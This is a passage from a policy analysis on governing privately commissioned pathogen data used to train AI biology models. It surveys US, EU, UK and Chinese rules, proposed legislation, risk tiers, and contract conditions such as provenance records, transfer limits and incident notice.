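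Identity checks can have the same effect. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer, favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge each case. This would be fairer to a good scientist at an unfamiliar institute, but it would take longer and could make decisions less consistent.

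A public facility would remove some of the disadvantage. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a TRE that small laboratories could use, because few could afford to build one with enough secure computing power for AI. If the data and computers are in a central facility, a small university does not need to secure its own copy. Fees would support the running costs, but high fees would put small laboratories at a disadvantage again. The facility could charge companies more and let small academic groups use it free, which would require a continuing subsidy.

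Judd proposes a pilot led by the US Department of Energy in which agencies keep their own data but share one system for searching it and approving users. He says a researcher studying microbial diversity may now have to use ten or more databases, each with its own procedures. Under his plan, most data would need little or no verification, and one approval process would cover the sensitive data. A single approval would help small groups most, since they have the fewest people to handle paperwork. It would also make a wrongful refusal more damaging, because the applicant would be shut out of all the sensitive data.

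A facility run by the US government might not help scientists elsewhere. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that foreign users and developers might struggle to take part. One also pointed out that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An international organisation might win their trust more easily, but it would have to deal with export controls and many countries' privacy laws.

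Bloomfield and colleagues also call for guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body for decisions about a dataset's tier and a researcher's access. They do not specify how long reviewers should have or what should happen if they miss the deadline. Automatically approving overdue applications would be reckless for the most sensitive data, but refusing them would make the guarantee worthless. They could instead go to a second panel with the power to decide them within a few days. Automatic approval might be acceptable for the lowest restricted tier, where the controls are little more than registration and monitoring.

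For appeals to work, committees must also give written reasons, since an applicant who does not know why a committee refused cannot show that it was wrong. The committee might have to withhold details that would reveal sensitive data, but the appeal body could read the full version. If facilities also published their waiting times and refusal rates by type of institution, outsiders could check whether small laboratories were waiting longer or being refused more often.

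## What can governments, funders and data buyers require?

Almost none of the rules governments have made for dangerous biology, personal data or AI apply to a company that pays a private laboratory to measure how a virus behaves and keeps the results to itself. Those rules mostly apply to laboratories that take public money, anyone who handles human genetic data, and developers of chatbots. The table shows the status of the main rules in late 2026.

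| Rule or body | Status | Does it control privately commissioned, non-human data? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | In force, with penalties | No. It covers possession of listed pathogens and toxins |
| US policy on high-risk life sciences research | Issued in July 2026, with agency guidance due by January 2027 | Only indirectly, through the experiments that produce the data |
| US policy on screening DNA orders | Issued in November 2026 | No. It covers what federally funded laboratories buy |
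| US Justice Department rule on bulk data | In force since April 2025 | No. Its biological provisions cover human data |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Barely. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | No. Its main biosecurity duties would fall on sellers of products such as synthetic DNA |
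| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Announced in October 2026 | No. It will do research and has no regulatory role |
| China's rules on human genetic resources | In force | No. They cover human material and data |

### American rules follow federal money

Apart from the Select Agent Program, the United States has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Judd points out that this programme governs who may hold a listed pathogen but not who may read its genetic sequence. Many of those sequences are in public databases.

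The newest restrictions are conditions on funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still get federal money if an independent review body finds that they do not meet that definition. The body should normally decide within 90 days.

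The policy covers some privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science funding must assess all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded projects of these kinds to its main federal funder every year. A company laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though not doing so could count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The policy leaves the question of private funding to a working group.

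The policy restricts experiments more than data. Reviewers can require a funded project to protect its computers, limit transfers of technology and warn journals before submitting a paper, which gives them some control over the results. But a laboratory could measure thousands of natural variants without making any of them more dangerous, and in that case the policy would not limit who trains a model on the measurements. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

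Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* describes a shift from lists of pathogens to a broader test of risk. Pannu and colleagues recommended a similar approach for testing AI models. The broader test requires scientists to judge more cases themselves, and infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July to issue guidance. Mondaq gives 120 days, but that is the official deadline for listing the foreign entities of concern.

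On 5 November 2026 the White House added a policy on synthetic DNA. The Congressional Research Service reports that anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers who check the customer and the sequence. The policy replaces a framework that the same administration had withdrawn. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls the system workable for federally funded science and wants Congress to extend it to other buyers. With or without that extension, the policy would affect a commissioned dataset only if the laboratory had to order DNA to make it, and the checks would end when the DNA arrived.

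Nothing comparable has applied to models since January 2025, when the US government revoked the 2023 order that required reporting. Congress has passed no broad law on AI.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data comes closest to regulating transfers of biological data between companies. It bars deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or companies and people tied to them, access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, even with the names removed. But the rule does not cover data on animals, plants or microbes, or data on pathogens found within human datasets. For example, it would not stop a company from selling measurements of a virus to a Chinese buyer, though export controls on technology might apply to some of those measurements, depending on what they would help the buyer do.

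The rule sets a useful precedent for sales to countries other than the six restricted ones. An American company that sells bulk human genetic data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer agree by contract not to pass the data on to the restricted countries. The company must also report any breaches of that contract it learns of.

The November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission calls for uniform security and access standards for outside collaborators who use the mission's datasets and models. The standards do not cover datasets that a company buys elsewhere. In May 2026, Judd warned that agencies were gathering biological data for the mission without coordinated governance.

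### Europe and China

In the EU, a company that trains a general-purpose model on commissioned data must mention the data in its public training summary, but only in broad terms. This duty probably doesn't apply to most models of proteins or DNA, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models are expected to assess biological risks, and the code lists filtering of training data as one possible safeguard. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

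The proposed EU Biotech Act would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, but the European Parliament and national governments must approve it first. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the UK and New Zealand. Governments seem to find it easier to agree on checking DNA orders than on checking data, perhaps because a DNA order has a seller, a customer and a package that somebody can hold back.

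The UK has chosen to build a new institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the lab gets £100 million of the £165 million in government money for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The rest pays for disease surveillance and for vaccines and treatments against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in computing, model access and technical support, but this does not fund laboratory measurements.

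The UK's planned biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer. Its partners include Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy of creating AI institutions outside government departments. The announcement sets no terms for the data the lab will use or produce. The lab cannot bind a private company, but it could attach conditions to any data it pays for.

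China regulates human genetic resources closely. Foreign organisations may not collect samples there themselves, and a Chinese partner must notify the authorities before sending genetic information abroad. Some transfers need a security review, including those with genome sequences from more than 500 people. Detailed rules issued in 2023 leave out protein and clinical data, and the scheme has never covered microbes. A general data-security law also lets officials restrict exports of data they consider important, which could include measurements of dangerous viruses if officials designate them.

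The gap for non-human data exists because privacy law protects people and biosafety law covers physical agents that can escape. A table of measurements of a virus falls under neither, so nobody was responsible for regulating it before AI models could learn from it.

### Proposals for a law that covers everyone

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would turn their risk tiers into precise rules and ideally give scientists a simple tool for classifying their data. A trained committee at each institution or in each region would review those classifications, and the Board would handle the most worrying types of experiment.

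The rules would apply to everyone who produces such data. NIH's biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept its grants, so companies can do similar work under voluntary commitments alone. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to be independent because they think NIH and the institutions it funds are too close to the work to judge its risks. NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research and has also overseen much of it, and the institutions review their own scientists.

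Their plan doesn't fully avoid that problem, because a university committee would still make most of the decisions. Scientists would appeal a tier that was too strict, but nobody involved would have a reason to appeal one that was too lenient. Random audits could help. Under the July policy, the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. If it audited a full quarter, a laboratory that made four false declarations would have about a two in three chance of being audited at least once.

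A US law that stopped a company from publishing its own measurements could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Rules on who may download data from a government-funded facility would be easier to defend, as would conditions that a laboratory accepts in exchange for payment.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write a first version if Congress doesn't act soon. There is precedent for this. NIH developed protections for human volunteers at its own research hospital before legislatures took up the subject, and it worked with geneticists on the early guidelines for gene splicing. But a version that bound only NIH's grantees would leave out the private buyers that the Board is meant to reach.

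Judd's memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) deals with data that the US government already funds. Alongside the shared approval system, he proposes a single data-use agreement to replace each agency's own. Users of moderate-risk data would have to prove that they belong to a recognised institution, and sensitive categories would have extra terms. For example, users of detailed data on listed pathogens would need biosafety credentials and would have to accept monitoring.

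Judd would generally make sequence data available to anyone who clicks to accept standard terms, but he treats sequences from listed pathogens as sensitive exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues' tiers would require managed access for new sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants. Judd's rule is easier to apply and would inconvenience fewer researchers, but because it relies on a list of pathogens, it could miss a new virus.

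His agreement could also reach companies through government contracts. He wants the White House budget office to help draft it, because that office has authority over federal purchasing rules and could write the terms into those contracts. A company that sold data to an agency would then have to accept them.

Two reports from August 2026 propose that the government produce more data. According to Axios, RAND's report sets out nine strategies against people who might use AI to make a biological weapon, and Guerra's call for "biodata factories" with tiered access accompanied it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center propose both a national data foundry and risk tiers. A public facility can classify the data it makes from the start, so these plans would need less new law than the Pathogen Data Board, but they would not affect a private laboratory that never uses the facility.

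*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), by RAND researchers, also ranks safeguards by how practical they are. Its priorities include removing information from models, enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, and screening audit logs before a company makes DNA. A separate Belfer Center paper warns that excessive regulation could slow American biomedicine while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse, which describes the problem fairly but gives little help in choosing a rule.

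### Bills before Congress

Judd and the Congressional Research Service list several US bills that touch on the subject, but describe none of them as creating a Pathogen Data Board or restricting access to privately made pathogen data.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) bears most directly on misuse. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would require sellers of synthetic genes to screen their orders and customers, whoever funds the buyer. It would also create a testing programme for biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in federal authority, which might identify the gap in data rules. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also supports the bill, and the House has a narrower one, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate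 on AI Biorisk*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening.

The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define when a biological dataset is ready for AI. The bill is meant to make data more useful, but common definitions would also make provenance records easier to check. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, with some attention to biological and chemical threats. S. 4363 would add engineering biology to the next national assessment of biological threats, and S. 1387 would create an office to coordinate biotechnology policy.

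On 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described these subjects as matters for Congress to consider. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its supporters would have to introduce it again.

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers of the most advanced models test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Laboratories that supply the training data would have none of these duties.

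### Why the moment of commissioning matters

When a buyer commissions data, the parties know who is paying, which laboratory will do the work, and what the data are for. These facts may be hard to establish later. For example, a database curator who receives the measurements after two years may see only a file and a sender's name.

The buyer also has leverage over the laboratory that a regulator often lacks. The buyer can choose a laboratory with good security, refuse to pay for unnecessary measurements, and withhold the final payment until the records are complete. None of this requires a new law, so a foundation could add these terms to its next grant.

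Biohub, the Department of Energy, the OpenAI Foundation and a few AI companies account for much of the publicly announced spending, so a fairly small number of funders could set a standard for others to follow. The BDL tiers would leave most of the data they buy unrestricted, so most projects would only have to add a short statement explaining why their data is unrestricted.

Commissioned data are only part of the supply. Licensed data already exist, and the owner may not know how many copies former staff or partners have kept. A developer that generates data in its own laboratory signs no contract for them. It could adopt the same conditions as internal rules, but no outsider could enforce them.

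### Five conditions for a contract

The conditions in the table combine the proposals and rules described above. None of the sources lists them together in this form.

| Condition | What the contract would require | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification before collection | The lead scientist proposes a tier, and someone independent of both parties confirms it. Unexpected results reopen the decision | The BDL proposal |
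| Provenance record | The laboratory records samples, permissions, methods, changes and risk tier as it works | Judd's standard fields |
| Limits on transfer | Only named users get the data. Anyone who receives them, or a model trained on them, accepts the same limits | The BDL proposal, with the Justice Department rule as a precedent for contract terms |
| Review before release | A reviewer checks the tier again before publication or sale, by an agreed deadline | Output checks at secure facilities |
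| Incident notice | The laboratory and buyer report leaks, unauthorised use and unexpectedly dangerous results within 24 hours | The July policy, which sets a 24-hour limit for some unexpected results |

Classifying an atlas of uninfected human cells might take an afternoon. Once the reviewer agreed that the biosecurity tiers did not restrict the data, the transfer limits would no longer apply. Only the provenance record and any privacy terms would remain.

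The health agency's antibody measurements would need all five conditions. Suppose the agency and the laboratory agree on BDL-3 before work starts, and six months later some variants turn out to be worse than natural ones. The laboratory would stop work, tell the agency within a day, and wait for the reviewer to decide whether the data now belong in BDL-4. The contract should also settle who pays while the work is on hold, because a laboratory that bears the cost has a financial reason to overlook the problem.

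Review before release need not delay publication. At Biohub, for example, a reviewer could check a dataset during the commercial funders' embargo year, so that harmless data became public the day the embargo ended. If the review started only then, it would lengthen the funders' head start.

The transfer limits are the hardest to draft because they have to cover models as well as data. If they covered every model trained on any commissioned data, ordinary drug-discovery models would be almost impossible to share. The limits should therefore cover only models trained on data in the restricted tiers, and perhaps only in those tiers where the model weights would have to stay inside a secure facility.

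### Weak incentives and secrecy

Suppose the conditions add $200,000 to a $10 million contract (both figures are invented). The buyer pays the full $200,000, but everyone benefits from the slightly lower chance of a disaster. A laboratory that insists on the conditions may lose the work to one that doesn't. The buyer and the laboratory also both save money by choosing a lower tier, so neither is likely to question a classification that is too lenient. Paying reviewers from a common fund instead of each project's budget would give them one less reason to accept such a classification.

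Large funders could adopt the same terms together, so that laboratories could not compete by dropping them. Governments could go further and require any laboratory that takes federal money to use the terms in its private contracts. The July policy already extends reporting duties to such laboratories' private work, so this would expand an existing obligation. Hopkins recommends using federal purchasing power to spread DNA screening, and the same approach could work for data. A law would still be needed to reach companies that sell only to private buyers and do not seek public contracts.

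Secrecy is a more serious weakness. The two parties to a contract can usually agree to drop any clause, and outsiders may not know the contract exists. Voluntary conditions are therefore weakest where they matter most, when both sides want to keep sensitive work secret.

Confidential registration would help with data in the restricted tiers. The parties could tell a public body the buyer, the laboratory and the tier without handing over any results. Agencies already promise to treat reports of privately funded work under the July policy as proprietary business information where appropriate. Judd warns that bringing federal datasets together without tiered controls would give attackers a single target. A list of the most sensitive private projects would carry a similar risk, so the register should hold only what an inspector needs.

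Registration would catch careless or nervous buyers, but not one that intended harm and was willing to lie, so the laboratory should have its own duty to report.

### Competition between countries

A buyer that dislikes one country's rules can send the work to another. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, and notes that customers could avoid American screening by ordering elsewhere. Data are easier to move than synthesized DNA because they don't have to pass through customs.

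Hopkins expects that American screening requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. A large data buyer could likewise use its spending to impose the same contract terms on laboratories in Boston, Bangalore or Shenzhen. Enforcing those terms in a foreign court would be slower, so the buyer should rely more on choosing the laboratory carefully and keeping the data on its own systems.

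The stricter July policy forbids federal funding for life-science research involving countries or entities of concern. This limits what such countries can learn from American projects, but it also removes the contracts through which American funders might have asked laboratories in those countries for matching safeguards. No contract condition will restrain a government that commissions dangerous measurements for its own purposes.

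### What an international agreement would have to cover

Since 2011, WHO has required companies that receive influenza viruses with pandemic potential from its laboratory network to sign a standard contract and offer something in return, such as a share of their vaccines. These contracts mainly cover physical samples, so a company that needs only the published sequence may owe nothing.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain to other pathogens. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments, donating at least half of that. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until they had adopted the annex. In negotiations on it, many developing countries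 wanted users to register and accept binding terms before they could download sequences. Several richer countries with large drug industries preferred fewer conditions. The United States, which had given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, took no part in adopting the agreement.

Registration could let a country that supplied a sequence learn who had used it and might owe the country a benefit, and it could give biosecurity officials someone to contact after a suspicious download. But the WHO scheme aims to get sequences to as many qualified laboratories as possible, as fast as possible, while proposals to control pathogen data would deliberately slow some sharing. Those proposals also concentrate on functional measurements, which an agreement about samples and sequences may barely cover.

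An agreement on commissioned pathogen data would need a common definition of what it covers, including measurements and the models trained on them. It would have to bind private laboratories as well as public ones, and let a researcher approved in one country use data held in another. Governments would also need to agree on the conditions for lifting restrictions in an outbreak, or a country that was slow to decide would delay everyone who needed its data. Poorer countries would reasonably ask for guaranteed access to the secure facilities, because they might otherwise supply the samples and be denied the results.

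Verification would be harder than any of these. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body, and a dataset is easier to hide than a laboratory. A country could break a promise to restrict data without anyone noticing. Bloomfield and colleagues take encouragement from the Human Genome Project's common rules on data, but its members had agreed to publish, so everyone could see who hadn't.

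ChinaTalk recommends that talks between the United States and China start with DNA screening, because it is narrow and relatively easy to verify. For data, governments could start with the top tier and with projects they fund, where each can at least inspect its own laboratories and show the others how it inspects them.
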